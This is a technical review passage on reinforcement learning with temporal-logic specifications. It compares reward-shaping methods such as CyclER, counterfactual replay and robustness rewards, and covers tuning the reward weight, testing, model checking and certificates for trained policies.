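The task rewards of the LCER agents vary widely, although the zeros in the visits columns are much more consistent. In ButtonsEnv the standard deviation of the reward is larger than the average, which suggests that some agents found rich clusters of bonus regions and others found very little. The regions' positions changed between training runs, so luck with the layout may explain much of the variation. The averages of 103.4 and 118.8 are therefore poor estimates of what an agent gains by ignoring the formula.

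The comparison is also less fair in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv than in FlatWorld. In those two environments, CyclER used measurements of the robot's distance from each zone, button and gremlin, and LCER did not, so part of CyclER's advantage there may come from the extra information. In FlatWorld, CyclER used only the automaton.

Even without a task reward, an agent can have trouble with sparse rewards. One FlatWorld agent trained by LCER on the proxy alone completed a single round, then turned back and made no obvious progress towards the next one. On an easier formula, with only red and yellow to visit and no task reward, LCER learned the task consistently, but CyclER learned it faster and reached a higher proxy reward.

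### How CyclER rewards progress

CyclER replaces the single reward at the accepting state with smaller rewards for the stages that lead to it. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the automaton for every path from the initial state to an accepting state, and every cycle from one accepting state to the next. It leaves out paths and cycles that contain unnecessary loops.
2. The agent completes a run. The program records which automaton transitions the agent has taken since its last accepting visit.
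3. The program divides the run at the accepting visits and scores each part against every path or cycle on the list. A path with n transitions gives 1/n for each of its transitions that the agent took, counting each transition once.
4. For each part of the run, the program keeps the path or cycle with the highest total and assigns its rewards to the steps where the agent earned them.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with the short FlatWorld run from the product example, which ends when the agent reaches green. They list three paths from the initial state to the accepting state:

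| Event | Automaton | Path 1 → 0 | Path 1 → 2 → 0 | Path 1 → 2 → 3 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches red | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Agent crosses open ground | stays at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reaches green | 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The first path requires a point that is red, green and yellow at once, and the second requires a point that is both green and yellow. The third path has the highest total, so the agent receives 1/3 for reaching red and 1/3 for reaching green. (The complete automaton also has a path through a point that is both red and green. It would give this run nothing.)

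The unshaped proxy would also give this run no reward. With the weight of 400 that Shah and colleagues used for CyclER in FlatWorld, the first visit to red earns as much as 133 visits to purple, and the agent gets this reward long before it can complete a round.

The program has to compare paths because it has no information about the environment's layout. If a designer chose the path 1 → 2 → 0 in advance, the agent would receive a reward for red and nothing more, since green and yellow don't overlap in FlatWorld. Choosing the best match after each run avoids such dead ends.

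A completed round still earns a total of 1, but now in three instalments, so the shaped reward stays close to the original proxy. However, if a run ends with an unfinished round, the agent keeps the instalments it has already earned. A failing run can gain at most the equivalent of one extra accepting visit this way, which adds at most 0.02 to its rescaled proxy value when γ = 0.98. Shah and colleagues use this bound to prove that the best policy under CyclER is still approximately probability-optimal, if there is a fixed limit on how late a failing run can make its last accepting visit.

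CyclER helps less when the automaton has few stages. For FG x, "eventually stay in x forever", it gives the same reward as the unshaped proxy unless the designer can also measure how close the agent is to x. The number of cycles can also grow quickly, and the four-zone formula for ZonesEnv has 44. The researchers noticed no significant slowdown but expect more complex formulas could cause one.

### How an agent can game denser rewards

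Rewarding progress creates a new risk, because an agent may keep making "progress" without ever completing an accepting cycle. Shah and colleagues give an example in which state 3 is accepting and the accepting cycle is 3 → 1 → 2 → 3. The automaton also contains the loop 1 → 2 → 0 → 1, which never reaches state 3. Both cycles include the transition from 1 to 2. If the agent received 1/3 every time it took that transition, it could repeat the second loop forever and collect the reward each time.

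Eventual discounting makes this especially dangerous because it applies no discount between accepting visits. The reward from the loop would grow without limit, while a run that satisfies the formula earns at most 50 with γ = 0.98. After 150 laps of the loop, the agent would match that maximum without making an accepting visit.

CyclER prevents the loop by recording which transitions the agent has taken. It rewards each recorded transition only once, and clears the record only after the agent visits an accepting state. The record is part of the state the agent observes, because otherwise the same move would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, with no difference the agent could see. Hand-written reward machines, like those that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues combine with signal temporal logic, need a similar check, since the agent can learn to repeat any loop with a positive total reward.

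**Rewards for getting closer.** In ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, CyclER also rewards the agent for approaching the next target. Take a path with three stages in a space where the largest possible distance is 4 metres. Moving from 2 metres to 1.5 metres away from the target then earns 0.5/(4 × 3), or about 0.04. The formula in the paper uses the signed difference, so moving away loses what moving closer gained. This detail is essential. One sentence in the appendix suggests rewarding only positive differences, and under that rule an agent could step back and forth in front of the target forever and earn a reward for every step forward. (Read literally, the formula has another problem. It gives a reward only when the agent completes a stage, whereas the paper's examples also reward the approach.)

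**Robustness scores for the whole formula.** TLTL and BHNR use robustness scores differently. TLTL scores the whole run against the whole formula and gives the agent that score at the end. In ZonesEnv, the score for "in red" is minus the robot's distance from red. "Eventually" takes the highest score over the rest of the run, "always" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lowest score among its parts.

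These rules give a strange result for "keep visiting all four zones". At the last step, no later steps remain, so the score for "eventually red" is minus the robot's final distance from red. At earlier steps the score can't be lower, because the last step is still ahead. So the score of the whole run is minus the robot's final distance from the farthest zone, whatever it did before.

Suppose the four zones are small and lie at the corners of a 2-metre square. A robot that drives to the centre and parks there never visits a zone, but it scores −1.41, which is higher than the −2.83 scored by a robot that patrols all four zones perfectly and ends in one corner.

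This is consistent with the table, where the TLTL agents made no accepting visits. Shah and colleagues report that the TLTL and BHNR agents both learned to improve their robustness rewards, but these rewards did not correlate with satisfying the task. BHNR can score a shorter window of the run, but the best windows the researchers found were as long as a full training run, at 700 steps in ZonesEnv and 750 in ButtonsEnv. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 did not help either agent much in satisfying the formula.

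This failure resembles reward hacking more than the LCER failure does. The LCER agent had no information about the formula, while the TLTL agent had plenty of misleading feedback. A designer who looked only at the training reward would see steady improvement.

### Learning from what the agent did by accident

Some methods keep the reward unchanged and learn more from each run. Voloshin and colleagues developed counterfactual experience replay for this purpose. Because the automaton is completely known, a program can work out how the automaton would have moved from any other state.

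Suppose a FlatWorld agent has to reach red first but wanders into yellow. In the real run, the automaton stays in state 1 and the agent receives no reward. The program adds a copy of the same step with the automaton in state 3, where yellow is the next region to reach. In this copy, the automaton moves to the accepting state and the agent receives a reward of 1. The agent can therefore learn the last part of the round before it has mastered the first.

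For Q-learning, the program makes such copies of each step, one for each automaton state, and adds all the available jumps. PPO needs the rewards of whole runs, so the program recomputes the automaton's path through the run from each possible starting state. If the automaton has jumps, the program also adds versions of the run with jumps at different times.

Voloshin and colleagues compared learning with and without the copies on five tasks: two grid games, two FlatWorld tasks and a driving simulator. The copies clearly sped up learning on every task except driving. None of these tests included a separate task reward. When Shah and colleagues added one, the same method produced no accepting visits in any of their three environments.

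One likely reason is that the copies only help if the agent reaches the relevant places. An agent that heads for purple from the start rarely enters yellow. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) points to two other difficulties. The copies describe situations the current policy did not produce, so PPO and similar algorithms can't simply treat them as ordinary data. Some copies also describe impossible situations, such as an agent standing in blue while the automaton is still in a state that requires red next. These can mislead a neural network, which generalises from one example to others.

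*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) changes the goal recorded in past experience, rather than the automaton state. The method first separates the automaton transitions that lead to permanent failure from the others. The first kind define what the agent must avoid at each stage, and the second define the subgoals it must reach. The agent observes the position of its current subgoal.

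In hindsight experience replay, the program takes a place the agent actually reached and, after the run, treats it as if it had been the subgoal. If the agent misses red and ends up on open ground, the run is still an example of how to reach that position, and what the agent learns about reaching one position helps it reach others.

A separate network estimates how close the agent will come to violating a safety condition. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those estimated to be safe, so a high reward cannot compensate for an action estimated to be unsafe.

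Manganaris and colleagues tested the method with a point robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot on five tasks each. They compared it with a reward machine that uses counterfactual copies and shaped rewards, and with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal. All results are averages over five training runs.

The task most like the FlatWorld patrol requires the robot to alternate between two goals forever and never enter an obstacle region. A run counted as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps. The new method succeeded in 62.5% of runs with the point robot, 82.5% with the quadcopter and 77.5% with the four-legged robot. Both other methods scored 0% with all three robots.

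The Logical Options Framework succeeded in 76% to 100% of runs on the two tasks without a safety condition. On the three tasks with a safety condition, it succeeded in at most 15% of runs, even though the agent received a penalty of 1,000 for every violation.

Hindsight replay and the safety estimate both improved the new method's success rate. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, excluding the endless task. When the researchers replaced the safety estimate with the usual sum of expected costs, success on the tasks with safety conditions fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a robot arm in simulation to visit three positions inside a cabinet without touching its surfaces, and the same policy worked on a real arm.

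The safety rule, however, can allow actions that often lead to violations, because it only tests the average score of the worst moment in each run. If a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1, an action that leads to a violation 40% of the time averages 0.2 and still counts as safe. A designer could raise the threshold, but that would bring back a setting to tune. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the method is also limited to formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, which excludes FG y.

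### Calculating how promising each automaton state is

Like CyclER, the method of Bagatella and colleagues gives the agent intermediate rewards, but it calculates them from the automaton alone. It treats the automaton as a small random process with a guessed probability for each transition. It then computes the value of each automaton state, which is the expected eventually discounted reward from that state on. When the automaton moves, the agent receives roughly the new state's value minus the old one's.

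The hand-built FlatWorld automaton can serve as an example. To keep the numbers simple, ignore the shortcuts for overlapping colours and suppose that each possible transition out of a state is equally likely. While the automaton is waiting for a colour, it then stays, advances or fails with probability 1/3 each. With γ = 0.98, the values are:

| Automaton state | Value |
|---|---|
| Waiting for red | 0.14 |
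| Waiting for green | 0.28 |
| Waiting for yellow | 0.57 |
| Round complete | 1.14 |
| Failure | 0 |

Reaching red earns the agent about 0.14, and then reaching green earns about 0.28. Entering blue while waiting for yellow brings an immediate penalty of 0.57, whereas CyclER and the unshaped proxy give no immediate penalty. As long as the values stay the same, a loop that returns to its starting state without an accepting visit earns zero in total, because the gains and losses cancel.

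The guessed probabilities are deliberately far too optimistic. A real agent can't advance on every third step, but if the program used the frequencies observed early in training, before the agent has completed a round, the probability of acceptance would be zero. Every state would then have the value 0, and the intermediate rewards would vanish. So the program starts from the guess and gradually adjusts it as it observes real transitions.

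The method needs a failure state. If the formula were only "keep visiting red, green and yellow", the agent could never fail in the automaton, and acceptance would be certain from every state. Eventual discounting ignores delays, so all the states in which the agent still has to reach a colour would have the same value, and the agent would earn nothing for making progress. Bagatella and colleagues solve this by adding an artificial failure state.

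They prove that the extra rewards don't change which policy is best, provided that the policy keeps making accepting visits. In grid worlds, their method learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, counterfactual replay and a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, especially on the harder tasks. The results were much noisier with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a running two-legged robot. There, the method kept up with the best alternatives on the easier tasks and seemed to do better on the harder ones, but all these results concern only the formula, not the task reward.

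### Following the slope of a simulator

An agent that can find a reward only by chance has no signal showing which way to change its behaviour. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) use a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would affect everything that follows.

Ordinary labels are useless for this, because a robot just outside red gets the same label whether it moves slightly closer or not. The researchers replace them with soft labels, which give the probability that a proposition is true. If g measures how far the robot is inside red, with negative values outside, the probability is

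1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

At g = −0.5, the soft label for red is 0.38, and at g = −0.4 it is 0.40, so moving closer now raises the label. The automaton now has a probability for each state instead of a single current state, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. A small change in an action therefore produces a small change in the reward, which the simulator can trace back to the action.

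Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on a cart with a pole and on three robots with legs. The formulas for the robots required them to stay above a critical height, speed up and then stop. With the simulator's slopes, the agents reached a return above 0.8, where 1 means certain satisfaction, within 20 million steps on both the cart and the one-legged robot. Without the slopes, SAC learned nothing useful about the cart in any of its five training runs, even after 100 million steps, and PPO failed in one of its five. On the one-legged robot, PPO needed the full 100 million steps.

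All methods learned well when the researchers reduced each formula to a single "eventually" requirement, so the complexity of the full formulas seems to cause the difficulty. PPO and SAC did no better with the soft rewards than with ordinary ones. Smoother rewards alone were therefore not enough, and the improvement came from using the slope.

Soft labels can also distort the formula. At g = −5, well outside a forbidden region, the soft label still gives a 0.7% probability that the robot is inside. A robot that stayed there for 1,000 steps would appear to have only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding the region. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that the labels must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some distance, and rely on the computer's rounding for this. The designer therefore has to scale g steeply enough for the rounding to happen, but a very steep scale brings back the abrupt changes that soft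 labels were meant to remove.

### Which methods faced a separate task reward

Only Shah and colleagues tested these methods against the distraction that causes agents to ignore the formula. Bagatella and colleagues, Manganaris and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues trained on rewards derived from the formula alone. Their results show that the methods make a sparse proxy reward easier to find. This is necessary to stop an agent from ignoring the formula but, as with counterfactual replay, it may not be sufficient.

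| Method | Where the extra feedback comes from | What the designer needs | Result with a separate task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | Rewards for stages of the best-matching path or cycle | Several stages in the automaton, or distance measurements | 1.8 to 2.6 accepting visits in three environments |
| Counterfactual replay | Copies of experience with other automaton states | The automaton | No accepting visits in three environments |
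| TLTL and BHNR | Robustness scores for the formula | Distance measurements | No accepting visits in two environments |
| Automaton values (Bagatella and colleagues) | Rewards for moving to more promising automaton states | A failure state, real or artificial | Not tested |
| Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (Manganaris and colleagues) | Past runs with a different subgoal | Subgoal positions and a deterministic automaton | Not tested |
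| Differentiable simulation (Bozkurt and colleagues) | The effect of small changes in each action | A differentiable simulator and smooth measurements | Not tested |

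## Choosing the weight and testing the trained policy

An agent that ignores the formula may need a higher weight λ, while an agent that gives up task reward for tiny gains in the proxy needs a lower one. The theoretical lower bound on λ rarely helps, because it depends on a value gap that the designer doesn't know. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend finding λ by trial and error.

### The FlatWorld sweep

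The table lists agents trained in FlatWorld with four different weights. The last row adds the agent trained on the proxy alone in the paper's other experiment.

| Weight λ | Accepting visits per run | Task reward per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |
| Proxy only | 2.2 | 27.4 |

At a weight somewhere between 200 and 300, the agent switches from completing no rounds to completing two, and its task reward falls by almost half. Raising the weight further changes little.

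The objective doesn't explain the jump. If we ignore discounting, two accepting visits make up for the lost task reward at any weight above about (69.6 − 37.2)/2.0 = 16.2. At weights of 100 and 200, the agents would have scored far higher by following the formula, but they didn't learn to.

The size of the intermediate rewards may be part of the reason. With CyclER, the first visit to red earns a third of the weight λ, which is 33 at a weight of 100 and 100 at a weight of 300. An agent can earn at most about 46 from purple regions in a training run, after discounting. But at a weight of 200, the first visit to red was worth 67, and the agents still made no accepting visits. Without intermediate rewards, even a weight of 1,000 wasn't enough.

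The small decline from 37.2 to 34.3 could be noise. Agents with a weight of 400 earned 45.3 in the main comparison, so results from two experiments at the same weight differ by more than this decline. The proxy-only agent's result suggests that the task reward would eventually fall to about 27 if the weight kept rising.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the trade-off becomes less severe once λ is high enough for the agent to learn the formula. The figures fit this conclusion, but four weights in one environment are weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers say they have no systematic way to find a good weight. A weight that works for one reward or environment is also a poor guide to what will work for another. In the main comparison, the best weights for CyclER were 400 in FlatWorld, 200 in ZonesEnv and 100 in ButtonsEnv, while those for the robustness rewards were only 10 for TLTL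 and 1 for BHNR.

### A search procedure

A designer can organise the search as follows:

1. Train an agent on the LTL proxy reward alone. If it doesn't make repeated accepting visits, it needs denser feedback before the choice of λ matters.
2. Train another agent on the task reward alone. Its result shows how much task reward is available, and the first agent's result shows how much comes by accident.
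3. Divide the difference in task reward between the two agents by the difference in accepting visits. With 69.6 as the task-only figure, FlatWorld gives 42.2/2.2, or about 19. Well below that weight, the objective itself favours ignoring the formula.
4. Starting from that weight, keep doubling it until training runs with several random seeds all produce repeated accepting visits. Then try values between the last failure and the first success.
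5. Choose a weight slightly above the lowest one that works reliably. A much higher weight can only reduce the task reward of the best policy, while a weight right at the jump may fail with a new seed.

This procedure doesn't give the formula strict priority, since the chosen weight may be far below the theoretical bound.

For their main comparison, Shah and colleagues instead chose the weight with the most accepting visits for each baseline, using the task reward only to break ties. In the sweep, this rule would choose a weight of 400 over 300, giving up 2.9 units of task reward for 0.1 extra visits. An agent makes the same mistake when it sacrifices task reward for a negligible gain in the proxy. Treating visit counts within the margin of error as tied would avoid this in the choice of weight.

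### Adjusting the weight during training

Some algorithms adjust the weight automatically, as PPO-LTL does to keep violations under a limit. The designer sets a target v for the proxy value, and after each batch the program compares it with the measured value V:

new λ = max(0, λ + κ(v − V)).

Here κ controls the size of each change. The weight rises while the agent is below the target and falls once the agent is above it.

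Updating the weight automatically saves the designer from training an agent for each candidate weight, but the trained agent can still earn almost no task reward. Quint and colleagues used a self-adjusting penalty in Safety Gym. In one task, their agent kept 94% of an unconstrained agent's reward and committed 17% as many violations, but in another it kept only 0.5% of the reward.

Sparse rewards cause a further problem. Suppose the target is two accepting visits per batch, κ is 10 and the agent makes no accepting visits. The weight rises by 20 after every batch and reaches 1,000 after 50 batches. If the agent receives no intermediate rewards, the increase has no effect until the first accepting visit. By then the weight may be so high that the agent neglects the task reward. A designer can prevent this by capping the weight or by holding it constant until accepting visits occur.

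The target also has to be achievable. If the designer sets it to the highest possible proxy value, V can never exceed the target, so the update can never lower the weight, except through sampling noise. If no policy reaches that value, the weight grows forever, and the agent ends up improving the proxy no matter how much task reward it loses. Automatic updates therefore suit a designer who can accept slightly less than the best proxy value.

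A designer with a specific level of risk in mind can instead set a threshold on the satisfaction probability, as Wagner and colleagues do.

| Approach | What the designer chooses | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for λ | A weight, after comparing trained agents | Works with any learning algorithm | Needs many training runs, and the result may not transfer |
| Automatic updates | A target for the average proxy value or cost | Needs fewer training runs | The weight can grow too large if the agent finds no proxy reward or the target is unachievable |
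| Threshold on satisfaction probability | An acceptable level of risk | The setting has a direct meaning | The existing algorithm is for finite environments and has no finite-time guarantee |

### What to record during training

The total reward can hide both failures. At a weight of 400, raising the average number of accepting visits by 0.1 adds about 40 to the total, more than the agent's entire task reward in the sweep. The designer should therefore plot accepting visits and task reward separately.

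A third plot should show how many runs violate a "never" clause, because an agent that completes two rounds and then drives into blue has as many accepting visits as one that completes two rounds safely.

If the agent receives intermediate rewards, these also need their own plot. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, CyclER's shaped reward rose early in training and accepting visits increased slightly later. A rising shaped reward without accepting visits is therefore normal at first, but a warning sign if it continues.

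An agent can earn a stable reward without having learned the task. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, count training as converged when a moving average of the reward stays within a chosen tolerance over several checkpoints. They point out that an agent can converge to a poor policy, so they also measure task completion directly. The FlatWorld agents that settled near clusters of purple would pass a convergence test.

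### What a finite test can establish

Tests should use new runs, because the designer has already used the training results to choose the weight and perhaps the best version of the policy. They should also run the policy exactly as it will run in deployment. Removing PPO's action noise, for example, can change the satisfaction probability from 0 to 1.

Test runs should be much longer than training runs. The FlatWorld agent that turned back after one round would have passed a short test. An agent that makes two accepting visits in 120 steps should make about 20 in 1,200. If the count stops growing, the agent has learned to finish a round but not to repeat it.

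Even a long test can settle only some requirements:

| Requirement | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| F g (eventually green) | Yes, when the agent reaches green | No |
| G ¬b (never blue) | No | Yes, when the agent enters blue |
| GF y (yellow infinitely often) | No | No |
| FG y (eventually always yellow) | No | No |
| The full FlatWorld formula | No | Yes, when the agent enters blue |

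These answers assume the tester sees only the labels. A tester who also knows the environment can sometimes conclude more, for example that an agent stuck in a pit will never reach yellow again.

Adalat and Belardinelli use a syntactic test to recognise safety requirements, whose violation can be detected in a finite run. The designer first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to atomic propositions. If the result contains no "until", and therefore no "eventually", it is a safety requirement. In their system, violating one fixes the reward at zero or a negative value for the rest of the run, so the agent can't make up for the violation later.

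Repeated tests can put an upper bound on the risk of a violation, at a given level of confidence, but they can't show that the risk is zero. For example, it takes about 3,000 laps without a violation to rule out a risk of 0.1% or more per lap with 95% confidence.

### Calculating the satisfaction probability

If the product MDP is finite and its transition probabilities are known, a model checker can calculate the satisfaction probability. Shao and Kwiatkowska did this with PRISM. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a more recent method that combines COOL-MC with Storm. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC looks up the policy's action in each state it can reach and adds only that action's possible results to the model. The resulting model is a Markov chain because the policy fixes the action in every state. Storm then calculates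 the probability of the property on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

That work expresses its properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can specify requirements such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.99. For an LTL formula, the designer can build the chain from the product MDP and calculate the probability of reaching an accepting end component. Because the policy fixes every choice, a run that enters such a component can't leave it, so this is the probability that the policy satisfies the formula.

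Suppose wind gives a FlatWorld agent a 0.1% risk of entering blue on each lap. The agent has a 90% chance of passing a 100-lap test, but the model checker would report a satisfaction probability of 0, because the agent will eventually enter blue. If the agent only needs to work for 1,000 laps, the designer can instead compute the probability of avoiding blue for that long, which is about 37%.

The model checker can also calculate the highest probability of satisfying the formula that any policy could achieve. A trained policy that achieves 0.90 may be excellent if the maximum is 0.91 and poor if it is 1.

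Calculating that maximum takes more work than checking one policy because it involves every possible action. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) notes that finding the best policy exactly becomes infeasible for larger environments, while checking a trained policy requires exploring only the states it can reach. The paper also mentions ways to find which inputs a policy relies on, such as removing an input or shuffling its values. Doing this to the automaton state would show whether an agent uses its record of progress on the formula. If shuffling the automaton state doesn't change the agent's actions, the agent is probably ignoring the formula.

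*COOL-MC* (2026) also applies COOL-MC to maintenance policies for a network of bridges. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models that choose actions. The decisions must be memoryless because the checker needs one fixed answer for each state.

All these results depend on the accuracy of the model. The sepsis study estimated its transition probabilities from 2001 to 2012 hospital records, so its policies may not suit current clinical practice. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use Storm with ranges of probabilities instead of exact values. This helps with many properties but may not help with a "never" clause. If the risk of entering blue on each lap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1%, the satisfaction probability could be either 1 or 0.

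The other main limit is the number of states. A version of FlatWorld with 40 × 40 cells and five automaton states has 8,000 product states, few enough to check easily. A robot that observes 20 measurements, each rounded to one of ten values, could have 10²⁰ states before counting those of the automaton. The policy may visit only a small fraction of them, but even that fraction could be too large to check.

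### Proofs for continuous environments

Some researchers avoid dividing a continuous environment into cells by looking for a supermartingale certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state and whose expected change is constrained as the agent acts. For "never enter blue", the function must be at least 1 in blue, never negative, and never expected to increase from one step to the next. The agent's probability of ever entering blue is then at most the function's value at the starting state. A starting value of 0.02, for example, proves that the agent avoids blue with probability at least 0.98.

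Recurring visits need a different condition. If the function is never negative and its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside yellow, the agent must return to yellow with probability 1, since the function can't fall forever.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) develop such proofs for omega-regular objectives. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects these proofs with value functions, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate.

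A certificate is a proof only if its conditions hold in every relevant state, including states the agent never visited in training. Checking this requires a model of the environment and can be difficult when the policy is a large neural network. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about monitoring certificates while a system operates. Monitoring can expose a faulty certificate, but it covers only the states the agent encounters.

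### Diagnosing a failed result

The separate plots and the two comparison agents usually narrow down the cause of a problem. Changing λ is the right response to only some of the possible causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High task reward, no accepting visits | The agent hasn't found the proxy reward, or the weight is too low | Train on the proxy alone. If that works, raise λ; otherwise add intermediate rewards |
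| Tiny proxy gains, falling task reward | The weight is too high, or the proxy rewards faster laps or wider safety margins | Lower λ, set a threshold, or stop rewarding improvements that the formula doesn't require |
| Rising shaped reward, still no accepting visits late in training | The agent can collect intermediate rewards without completing a round | Reward each stage only once per round, and subtract reward when the agent moves away from its target |
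| Accepting visits stop increasing in longer tests | The agent has learned to finish one round but not to start the next | Train on longer runs, or start some runs from later automaton states |
| Clean test runs, low calculated satisfaction probability | Rare failures add up over an infinite run | Remove action noise, forbid risky actions, or specify how long the agent must operate |
| Satisfied formula, unwanted behaviour | The formula omits a requirement, or a label is wrong | Correct the formula or the labelling function, then train again |
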